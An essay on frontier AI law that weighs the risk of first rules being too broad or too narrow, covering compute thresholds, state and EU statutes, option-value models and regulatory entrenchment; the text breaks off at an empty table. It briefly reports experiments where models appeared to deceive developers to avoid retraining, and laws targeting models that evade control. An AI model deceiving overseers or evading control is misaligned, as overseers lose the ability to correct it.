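# Whether first rules for frontier AI should be too broad or too narrow

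## What makes a first rule on frontier AI too broad or too narrow?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws aimed at such models. The main concern behind these laws is that a very capable model could help somebody make a biological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control. Legislators had to write these first rules before anyone knew how dangerous the models would become, so each law rests on a guess about which models and companies deserve attention. If the guess is wrong, the law may burden developers whose models threaten nobody, or it may miss the model that does the damage. Much of the dispute over first rules is about which of these mistakes a legislature should risk, given that somebody will have to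 correct it later.

### Rules as proxies

The terms for the two mistakes come from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article on rules for new technologies, applies his 1991 account to AI. Lawmakers often cannot write down their purpose in a form that anyone could obey or enforce, so they write down a proxy, something easier to observe that tends to go along with what they care about. A rule is over-inclusive, or too broad, where the proxy catches cases that the purpose gives no reason to catch, and under-inclusive, or too narrow, where it misses cases that the purpose gives reason to catch. Most real rules have both faults at once.

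Whether a rule is too broad or too narrow depends on its purpose, and people who argue about breadth are often arguing about purpose without noticing. The standard example is a rule that the philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous, "no vehicles in the park." If its only purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is too broad, because it keeps out many vehicles that emit none. If its purpose is to stop people from playing loud music on speakers, the rule is too narrow, because most speakers are not in vehicles. Hart used the example to make a different point, that "vehicle" has a settled core (a car) and a doubtful fringe (a bicycle, a toy car). Such vagueness is a separate problem, because even a precise rule can be badly suited to its purpose.

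Schauer's example is a "Speed Limit 55" sign. Some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe and some driving below it is dangerous, yet the number works better than an instruction to drive safely, because drivers can follow it and police can enforce it consistently. Any usable rule will fit some cases badly, so catching a harmless model is not by itself an objection to a law on frontier AI. A critic has to show that the harm from the poor fit outweighs the benefit of a simple rule.

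The two errors also tend to have different causes. Lawmakers who confidently make a wrong prediction usually write a rule that is too narrow. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress expected digital audio tape to take over home recording, so it wrote royalty rules around tape recorders and left copies on computer hard drives out of the definition. When an early mp3 player reached the market, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply to it. Lawmakers with only a vague idea of their target are more likely to write a rule that is too broad. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans access to a computer "without authorization", which, read literally, made criminals of people who shared a password with a partner, until courts narrowed it. A legislature dealing with AI could make either mistake, by assuming that one way of building models will prevail or by legislating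 against dangerous AI in general.

The purpose of a rule on frontier models is unsettled. In 2023 Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who had run a series of workshops on the subject, distinguished two meanings of "frontier AI". It can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a category that moves as the field advances, or any model above a certain level of risk. A model that leads the field today will trail it in a few years, but it will be just as able to help with a weapon as it was on release. A law that still covers it is too broad if the purpose is to watch the cutting edge, but appropriate if the purpose is to control dangerous models.

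California's legislature recognized that Senate Bill 53 was more likely to prove too narrow than too broad. In the bill's findings, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, the legislature called for a law that tracks the most advanced systems and spares smaller companies behind the frontier. In a later finding, it acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

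### Four dimensions of breadth

So far, "broad" has referred to how many cases a rule covers. Laws also differ in what they require, how long they last, and whether they stop other lawmakers from acting. A law can be broad in any of these respects and narrow in the others.

People most often confuse coverage with burden. A rule requiring two hundred firms to report serious incidents has broad coverage but a light burden. A licensing rule, which forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, has narrow coverage but a heavy burden if only five firms need the licence. Five is a realistic number, since *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of firms producing frontier systems in the United States at five to ten. We can't tell from the number of firms covered which rule does more harm if it is mistaken. An unnecessary report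 takes some of a harmless developer's staff time, whereas an unnecessary refusal keeps a useful model off the market.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is in substance a registration, but its burden is easy to misread because it has the form of a licence. The statement lists owners, addresses and contact persons, and the Act contains no step at which an official approves or rejects a model. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

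A rule's coverage also depends on which harms count. The three state laws cover "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or evasion of control. The laws would probably not cover ten thousand separate frauds that together cost a billion dollars.

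Neither SB 53's duties on developers nor the RAISE Act has an expiry date. The duties in an Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would lapse once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

The last dimension is how far a rule prevents other lawmakers from regulating the same subject. SB 53 covers a small group of companies, yet it displaces every city and county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. State laws can also have effects outside the state without displacing other laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

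One federal proposal is broader than California's law in some ways and narrower in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that two members of the US House of Representatives released in 2026. The draft would cover fewer developers, because it exempts any with revenue of $50 million or less. But it would require the largest developers to have independent audits every six months, while Illinois requires one a year and California and New York require none. It would also preempt some state laws, barring states for three years from enforcing those that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

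### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

All of these laws use training compute as a proxy to determine which models they cover. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, the process of adjusting a model's numerical parameters until it performs well. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

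Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations. The threshold in the American state laws is 10^26, and the European threshold is one tenth of that, 10^25.

Toner and Fist gave several reasons for using such a measure. For a given type of model, more training compute goes with more capability, so new abilities were likely to appear first in the models that used the most. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. And because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, a compute threshold automatically exempted small developers. SB 53's instructions for future revisions tell California's Department of Technology to consider whether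 a developer can work out its legal position before training begins. A compute threshold makes this easier, because a developer can plan its compute use in advance but can't test a model for dangerous capabilities before the model exists.

The weakness of the 10^26 FLOP threshold is that nobody derived it from evidence about danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no finding in machine-learning research shows that models above it are especially likely to cause a catastrophe; the supporters of an earlier California bill chose it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. The figure goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. That order set a second threshold at 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which suggests that its drafters did not think danger depended on compute alone.

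A threshold of 10^26 training operations is too narrow in some ways and too broad in others. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Reasoning models like it do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. The threshold also covers more models as compute gets cheaper. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

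Even what counts as training compute is debatable. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute repeated when a training run fails and restarts. The state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications after the original run, but they do not mention artificial data or restarts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law triggered by the developer's size, measured for instance by its annual research spending, though they accept that no one has yet found a property of models that works better than compute as a trigger.

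### Whom the current laws cover

Article 51 of the EU AI Act contains Europe's classification. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the consolidated version of July 27, 2026. DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, reprints the original wording, under which a model above 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the text of SB 315. The New York row reflects the March 2026 amendments, which aligned the state's definitions with California's.

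| Law | Published text | Training compute | Exceptions to the line | Who bears the heaviest duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | European Commission | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | Provider may rebut; Commission may designate other models | Providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | Duties apply from August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | AGORA | More than 10^26 FLOP | None | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Enacted September 29, 2025 |
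| New York RAISE Act, as amended | New York State Senate | More than 10^26 FLOP | Academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state; the public Empire AI consortium | Developers with revenue above $500 million | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois General Assembly | More than 10^26 FLOP | None in the definition | Developers with revenue above $500 million | In force from January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

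The European threshold is lower than those in California and New York, but more flexible. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider above the threshold may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model on its own decision. Officials can therefore exempt a low-risk model that the threshold covers or add a dangerous one that it misses. The California and New York statutes have no such process, so they cover a model just over 10^26 operations even if it is weak and exclude one just under even if it is dangerous. In exchange, developers get more certainty about whether the rules apply to them.

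The duties that come with crossing a threshold also differ between the EU and the American states. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the EU duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, which are to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. In the American states, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments.

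The revenue test measures a company's sales, including those of its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A minor laboratory inside a conglomerate easily meets the revenue threshold, while a start-up with billions in investment but nothing to sell yet does not, however capable its model is. In California and New York, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report also apply only to large developers. Smaller developers that ignore their duties break the law but don't face those fines, so in practice both statutes cover less than their definitions suggest.

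### What regulators do not know

Better drafting would remove some of these misfits, but others come from gaps in knowledge that legislators could not have filled. In 2023 Toner and Fist reported that experts disagreed a great deal about whether and when the severe risks would arrive. Two years later Ball and Ramakrishnan still described "considerable uncertainty and disagreement" about how to identify and measure frontier risks and when they would arise. They give deception as an example. In some experiments sophisticated models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, and researchers dispute whether these results are good evidence of how models behave outside the laboratory.

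The cost of training dangerous models is also uncertain, which matters because these laws assume it will be high. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites a simple image classifier with 93 percent accuracy that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. No one can say whether a dangerous capability would get cheaper that quickly, so it is unclear how long only companies large enough to meet a revenue test could afford to develop it.

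A rule's breadth also depends on the safeguards it requires. Toner and Fist thought it premature in 2023 to require specific tests or training licences, partly because the field had no agreed tests or mature risk-management practices for a law to adopt. The state laws address that gap by letting companies set their own standards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and their own safeguards, and to comply with what they publish, but it sets no minimum strictness for the thresholds.

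## How should the two errors be weighed if one is harder to undo?

A legislature that doesn't know how dangerous frontier models will become can expect to know more in a few years. It may then want to correct its first rule, and how much of the damage it can undo may depend on whether the rule was too broad or too narrow. Economists call the benefit of staying free to act on later knowledge option value, an idea they first developed for decisions about wild land. The idea also applies to AI rules, but it doesn't by itself favour broad or narrow ones.

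### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and people will later learn more about the area's value. They showed that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting, even for a planner who is not averse to risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD calls the added benefit of waiting quasi-option value, and describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

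In an invented example, a dam would earn 4 this decade and 10 in the next. If the valley stays wild, it is worth nothing this decade and either 0 or 24 in the next, with equal chances. A planner who ignores the chance to learn the valley's value compares 14 for the dam with an average of 12 for the valley, and builds. A planner who expects to know the value by the end of the decade can wait, then build if it is 0 (earning 10) or keep the valley if it is 24. Waiting is worth 17 on average, 3 more than building now.

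The result depends on the dam being irreversible. If the planner could remove it at no cost, the best plan would be to build at once, earn 4, and still make the better choice next decade, for a total of 21. The result also depends on the planner later learning what the valley is worth, because otherwise there is nothing to gain by waiting.

### Why option value cuts both ways

Like the dam, either error in a first rule can remove a later option. Suppose a legislature passes a broad licensing law, later learns that most of the licensed models were harmless, and lacks the votes to repeal it. It can then no longer choose lighter regulation. Now suppose the law is narrow, and a developer it doesn't cover publishes the weights (the numerical parameters) of a model that can help make a biological weapon, after which no statute can recall the copies. The OECD makes the general point that policy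 costs, like environmental damage, can be irreversible, because firms may have to buy equipment that has only one use.

People who agree on the value of keeping options open can still disagree about what to do. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option" and should often wait, while Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, call for radical efforts to keep options open because transformative AI may arrive. Rinehart borrows his term from corporate finance, where a firm that postpones an investment can usually still make it later. A legislature that postpones a law can also pass it later, but by then it may be too late to prevent the harm.

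Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way. An AI developer never gets back the staff hours it spent on an unnecessary report. But it stops losing hours once the legislature repeals the reporting requirement, whereas no change in the law can undo deaths in an epidemic. When comparing rules, it is therefore useful to distinguish losses that end when lawmakers correct the rule from losses that don't.

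### A worked model

The illustrative model below uses invented numbers with no particular unit, and nobody has measured the real values for frontier AI. In the model, a legislature must choose a broad rule or a narrow one, and only one of them will turn out to be right. Only choosing the wrong rule causes a loss.

- q is the chance that broad rules are necessary.
- b is the yearly cost of a broad rule that turns out to be unnecessary.
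- h is the yearly cost of a narrow rule where a broad one was necessary.
- T is the number of years until lawmakers know which rule was right.
- B is the number of further years they need to cut back a wrongly broad rule, and N the number they need to extend a wrongly narrow one.
- D is the irreversible loss that occurs under a wrongly narrow rule and that a broad rule would have prevented.

The expected losses are then:

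Broad rule: (1 − q) × b × (T + B)

Narrow rule: q × [h × (T + N) + D]

Let q = 0.2, b = 10, h = 20, T = 2, B = 10 and N = 2, and set D = 0 for now. The broad rule has an 80 percent chance of being wrong, which would mean a loss of 10 a year for twelve years, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 10 × 12, or 96. The narrow rule has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, which would mean a loss of 20 a year for four years, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 × 4, or 16.

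An irreversible loss of D raises the narrow rule's expected loss to 0.2 × (80 + D). The broad rule's expected loss is 96, so it is the better choice only if D is more than 400. If lawmakers could cut back a wrongly broad rule in two years instead of ten, its expected loss would fall to 32 and the break-even value of D to 80. With these numbers, each year of delay in correcting the broad rule adds 40 to the irreversible loss that would justify adopting it.

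Slow correction is only part of the reason the narrow rule does well in this example. Even when both corrections take two years, its expected loss is half that of the broad rule, because the broad rule is four times as likely to be wrong and causes only half as much loss per year when it is. If broad rules are as likely to be necessary as not (q = 0.5) and every other number stays the same, the break-even D falls from 400 to 40. Two people who agree about how hard regulation is to undo can therefore choose different rules because they disagree about the danger.

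D depends on the yearly chance of a disaster and the time spent without broad rules, as well as on the disaster's size. Suppose that broad rules are necessary, and that each year without them brings a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000. Over four years the expected irreversible loss is roughly 400, the break-even value. If lawmakers take ten further years to extend the narrow rule instead of two, the yearly losses continue for twelve years and the expected catastrophe loss rises to about 1,200. The narrow rule's total expected loss then triples from 96 to 288. A slow legislature is therefore a problem for advocates of narrow rules too, and a bigger one if the harm could be catastrophic.

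The model is biased toward broad rules because it assumes that they work. If a broad rule would prevent only half of the irreversible loss, the break-even D doubles to 800.

It also doesn't distinguish coverage from burden. Suppose a reporting duty with wide coverage costs 1 a year instead of 10. Its expected loss from being unnecessary is 9.6, below the narrow rule's 16 even without any irreversible harm. But a reporting duty prevents less harm than a licence does. If it prevented only half of the yearly harm, and lawmakers needed four years to replace it with something stronger, its total expected loss would be 17.6, about the same as the narrow rule's.

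### Permanent costs of broad rules, and rules that change what people learn

A wrongly broad rule can also cause a permanent loss, which the calculation has so far counted only for the narrow rule. A university group that abandons a line of research may not come back to it after repeal, and later reform can't help a patient who died while a useful medical model was waiting for a licence. Adding a permanent loss of 50 to the broad rule raises its expected loss from 96 to 136 and the break-even D from 400 to 600. Faster repeal can't remove this loss. If correction takes two years, the same permanent loss raises the break-even D from 80 to 280.

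How soon lawmakers learn the truth may also depend on the rule they choose. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whatever the planner does. *Quasi-Option Value*, a 1985 note by Hanemann and Fisher, calls this "independent learning". The assumption fits decisions about a valley better than decisions about AI. If a law bans training runs above a certain size, nobody can observe how the forbidden models would have behaved, so the evidence that might justify lifting the ban never appears. A duty to report incidents can speed up learning, because officials see problems that companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

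Suppose a ban means lawmakers take eight years to learn the truth instead of two, while reporting under a narrow rule lets them learn it in one. The ban's expected loss becomes 144 and the narrow rule's 12, and the break-even D rises to 660. A licensing rule would not necessarily cause such a delay. If applicants had to run informative safety tests, lawmakers might learn the truth in one year instead of two. But that would only reduce the broad rule's expected loss from 96 to 88, since most of the loss comes from the ten years it then takes to correct the rule.

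Learning quickly is not always good either. Under a narrow rule, lawmakers may learn from a catastrophe that they needed a broad one. T is then short only because society has already suffered D.

The table collects these cases. In each row everything else stays as in the base case.

| Change | Expected loss, broad rule | Expected loss, narrow rule, if D = 0 | Break-even D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 96 | 16 | 400 |
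| Cutting back the broad rule takes 2 years, not 10 | 32 | 16 | 80 |
| Extending the narrow rule takes 10 years, not 2 | 96 | 48 | 240 |
| Broad rules are as likely to be necessary as not | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| The broad rule also causes a permanent loss of 50 | 136 | 16 | 600 |
| Learning takes 8 years under the broad rule and 1 under the narrow rule | 144 | 12 | 660 |

### Easterbrook and Baker on errors that correct themselves

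Antitrust lawyers have debated for decades which kind of legal error lasts longer. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Easterbrook argued that judges should err toward tolerating doubtful business practices. If a court wrongly permits a monopolistic practice, the harm shrinks as high prices eventually attract rivals. But a ruling that wrongly forbids a useful practice binds every other firm as precedent, and "the benefits may be lost for good."

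He had two further reasons. Most forms of cooperation between firms are beneficial, so a court that excuses one it doesn't understand will usually be right. And a useful practice may cut the cost of every unit a firm makes, while a monopoly causes a loss only on the units it stops producing.

Easterbrook used a calculation to show why the frequency of harm matters. Suppose 5 percent of tying arrangements, in which a seller makes customers buy one product to get another, are harmful, and courts misjudge 10 percent of the cases they hear. Out of 1,000 arrangements, courts would correctly condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly condemn 95 of the 950 harmless ones. About two thirds of the condemned arrangements would be harmless. The same reasoning led him to support the flat ban on naked price-fixing, where nearly every case is harmful.

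He also described how a prohibition can suppress the evidence against it. A company accused of a forbidden practice will usually deny it, because admitting the practice and defending its benefits would be dangerous, so judges rarely hear the case for changing the rule. When the US government asked the Supreme Court in 1984 to reconsider its ban on manufacturers setting retail prices, the Court declined, noting that the defendant had not raised the point at trial.

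Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, denies that bad precedents outlast bad market behaviour. He cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which lasted more than eight years on average. Antitrust enforcement ended four fifths of them, so many would have lasted longer if left to market forces alone. By comparison, the Supreme Court took seven years to abandon one mistaken antitrust precedent and ten years to overrule another. Lower courts can also read a bad precedent narrowly, and Congress can override it.

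Lenient errors can also persist in the courts. For about a decade, lower courts mostly allowed makers of brand-name drugs to pay competitors to delay cheaper generic versions. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that these deals cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. The Supreme Court changed the approach in 2013.

Baker's evidence is better on cartels than on precedents. Two overruled decisions are a small sample, and they leave out any mistakes the Court never corrected. The ban on manufacturers setting retail prices lasted from 1911 to 2007, although the Court had softened it by 1919 and its merits are still disputed. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, a later essay in the Yale Law Journal, defends a more modest version of the original claim, in which the lure of monopoly profits limits the harm from lenient errors without correcting them perfectly. Even that version needs evidence about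 how long each kind of error lasts, and Baker is right that Easterbrook mostly assumed the answer.

Of Easterbrook's points, market correction applies least well to frontier AI. A cartel's high prices give rivals a reason to undercut it, but a model's capacity to help with a biological weapon gives competitors no similar reason to remove the danger. Customers may leave a developer whose product harms them, but most victims of an epidemic would never have been its customers. His claim that monopoly losses are limited also doesn't carry over if the harm is a catastrophe. His point about frequency applies much better. If few models above a compute threshold are dangerous and officials have poor tests for telling which, a licensing authority will refuse or delay many harmless models for each dangerous one it stops. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a single dangerous model could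 do.

### Catastrophe and unknown odds

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) tries to say when precaution is worth its expected losses. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, society pays a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while it gathers information. In the base case of the worked model, the premium for a broad rule is 80, the difference between expected losses of 96 and 16. The broad rule protects against a one-in-five chance of losing D, so it is worth the premium only if D exceeds 400.

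The principle is harder to apply when each side wants to protect a different status quo. Supporters of licensing want to freeze the spread of powerful models, while opponents want to freeze the growth of regulation. Sunstein himself accepts that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all sides of a problem, in which case somebody still has to estimate and compare them.

He has proposed separate precautions against catastrophic harm for two reasons. First, people tend to underestimate how much an unlikely catastrophe adds to the expected loss. In the worked model, if D is 10,000, the broad rule becomes the better choice once the chance that it is needed exceeds about 1.2 percent. Second, regulators sometimes face uncertainty in the strict sense, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

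Under that kind of uncertainty, the legislature has no value of q to put into the formulas. It could instead choose the rule whose worst case is least bad. In the base case, the loss is 120 from a wrongly broad rule and 80 plus D from a wrongly narrow one. The broad rule therefore has the smaller worst-case loss once D exceeds 40, a tenth of the earlier break-even value. Using this method leads to a very cautious approach to AI, but only while the worst case of regulation stays modest. If a broad rule might permanently prevent a cure for a major disease, its worst case could be enormous too, and the method may then favor the narrow rule.

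Experts on frontier AI disagree so much that treating q as unknown is reasonable. But comparing worst cases ignores how far-fetched a disaster is, so it treats every imaginable disaster as equally worth guarding against, which is less reasonable.

### Economic models of regulation under learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) formally models how quickly society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In the model, an economy can move each of its sectors from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capability. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

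A planner who wants the highest expected value should adopt the technology in a sector when

today's gain from switching > μ × λ × η × (discounted loss if the sector is stuck)

Here μ is the currently believed probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The planner should begin with the sectors where damage would be smallest and leave the others until μ has fallen.

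The paper's example uses a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50 percent chance of being stuck with the technology, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under the paper's formula, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years without one, and only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched by then. Most of the switching comes in the following two decades.

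If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because its growth makes a future disaster more damaging. Less is also lost by waiting, because the largest benefits lie far in the future. Where the damage would be small, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If regulators can't set such taxes, they can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date.

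Some of these assumptions fit frontier AI well. Developers would not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, and some decisions can't be undone once people have copied published weights. The assumption about learning fits less well. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse or safe use. They also assume that the rate at which disaster arrives stays constant as capability grows, but several years without a disaster from weaker models may be weak evidence about the risk from a much stronger successor. And their planner decides where people use a technology, whereas the frontier laws put duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can't confine a model to the safe sectors once its weights are public.

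Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer that privately learns about a technology's harms and benefits as it does research. The developer wants to go further than an equally optimistic regulator would. Research is irreversible, because nobody can unlearn how to build something. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether learning is possible at all, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

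The paper derives a policy with a fixed charge for entering risky research, no further charge as research continues, and a hard limit on how far it can go. Below the limit, the developer responds freely to what it learns. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit addresses what the paper calls weak optimism, where the absence of bad news keeps the developer just confident enough to continue, although the regulator would stop given the same information. Under a tax that rises with the amount of research, weak optimism can lead to unboundedly bad results for the regulator. When the regulator can also learn, it should move the limit as its own beliefs change, but not in response to the developer's confidence.

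The account of private knowledge and conflicting incentives fits AI companies, but the limit on research is harder to apply to them. Koh and Sanguanmoo measure research on a single scale and assume that the regulator can enforce a stopping point on it. Training compute, the obvious candidate for that scale, is only a rough proxy for danger, and the current thresholds trigger duties but don't cap compute. Their model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the possibility that a limit would push research to a rival in another country.

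Neither model includes a period like B in the worked example, when lawmakers know a rule is wrong but can't yet change it. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner relaxes restrictions as soon as the evidence allows, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's learning regulator can move its limit whenever its beliefs change. Both results therefore support tight early restrictions by an authority that can loosen them promptly. In the worked example, setting B at zero cuts the broad rule's expected loss from 96 to 16, the same as the narrow rule's, and any irreversible loss then favours starting broad.

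## Why might broad compute or licensing rules become entrenched?

In the worked model, most of the broad rule's expected loss came from the ten years lawmakers needed to cut it back. Whether ten years is realistic depends on politics. Winter and Bullock write that regulatory regimes tend to be "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", but they say little about the cause. Regimes persist partly because legislatures find it hard to change any existing law, and partly because some people come to depend on a particular law. More people come to depend on a licensing rule than on a duty to publish a report.

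### Why legislatures leave old laws in place

Repealing a US federal statute requires a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In the European Union, the Commission normally has to propose the change before the Parliament and the member states' governments can vote on it. Political scientists call each of these stages a veto point, because whoever controls it can stop the bill.

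A law has to get past the same veto points to pass, but it may pass during a scare, when many legislators want more regulation than they will want later. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains why a later majority may be unable to cut the law back as far as it wants. In an invented example, the hundred senators are ranked by the burden they would like to put on AI developers, from 0 to 10, and a scare produces a law with a burden of 7. A few years later, the senators in the middle of the ranking want 3, while the 60th senator, counting from the lightest end, wants 6. A bill to cut the burden needs the 60th senator's vote, and this senator would rather keep 7 than go below 5. The law therefore moves to 5, although most of the Senate wants something lighter. If the original law had set the burden at 6, the 60th senator would have blocked any cut.

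Veto points also stop a majority from strengthening a law that turns out too weak, so they favour whichever rule came first. They make broad rules harder to correct than narrow ones only if somebody wants to keep the broad rules.

### Who gains from keeping a broad rule

Companies that have already complied with a licensing rule may defend it. Suppose a licence costs a company 50 to obtain and 5 a year to keep. Before the company pays, repeal would save it both costs. Afterwards, repeal would save it only 5 a year and would spare a new competitor the initial 50. If that competitor would take more than 5 a year from the company's profits, the company is better off if the requirement stays, even if it opposed the requirement at first.

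Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* against early technology laws in general, on the grounds that a few large firms gain a lot from a rule that keeps rivals out and so organize to defend it. The losses fall on customers, who each lose a little, and on companies that don't exist yet and so can't lobby. The argument is weaker where large firms disagree. A chip maker wants as many customers as possible, and a developer that publishes its weights may find a licence much harder to operate under than one that keeps them private. Such firms could fund a repeal campaign.

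A licensing authority hires reviewers, and outside laboratories hire people to run the tests it requires. These people would lose work if the licence were repealed, but legislators will ask them whether it is still necessary because few others will know as much about it. Even an agency that wants to relax its own rules may struggle to. Dickinson describes how the procedures for changing agency rules have become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid using them, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification.

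Repealing a law achieves less once other jurisdictions have copied it. If four jurisdictions require the same safety tests and one drops them, a company that sells in all four still has to run the tests, so it has little reason to lobby for repeal in any one of them. The threshold of 10^26 operations has already outlasted the executive order it came from, because three states wrote it into their statutes.

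Officials have their own reason to be cautious. An official who approves a model that later helps someone start an epidemic can expect public hearings and a ruined career. If the official instead delays a harmless model for a year, most of the people it would have helped will never find out. Officials will therefore tend to require more tests than the danger justifies and to resist proposals to require fewer.

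These incentives are much weaker under a law that only requires reporting above a compute threshold. Developers don't need approval, compliance costs do little to keep competitors out, and the agency needs few staff. A mistaken reporting duty may still last for decades because it costs too little for anyone to bother repealing it, but that low cost also means it does less damage while it lasts.

### A frontier licence from application to decision

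None of the four laws described earlier requires a licence, but licensing was a leading proposal in 2023. That year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework built around licences, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* supported a similar tiered federal scheme.

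The most detailed early discussion was in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 contributors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper considered requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. Its main reasons for licensing development were that a thief could steal a model before release and that a company could use a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

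They thought licensing would be warranted only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate, and that licences for the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that regulating too early could make rules hard to change, that industry could capture regulators who lacked expertise, and that regulation can strengthen established companies. Their suggested remedies included regular reassessment of the rules, subsidies for smaller developers, and a waiting period before regulators take jobs with the companies they used to supervise.

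*Certified Safe* (2024) turns the idea into a procedure, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. The table lists the steps and adds where the incentives described above would take effect.

| Stage | What the company and the regulator do | Who acquires a reason to keep the licence |
|---|---|---|
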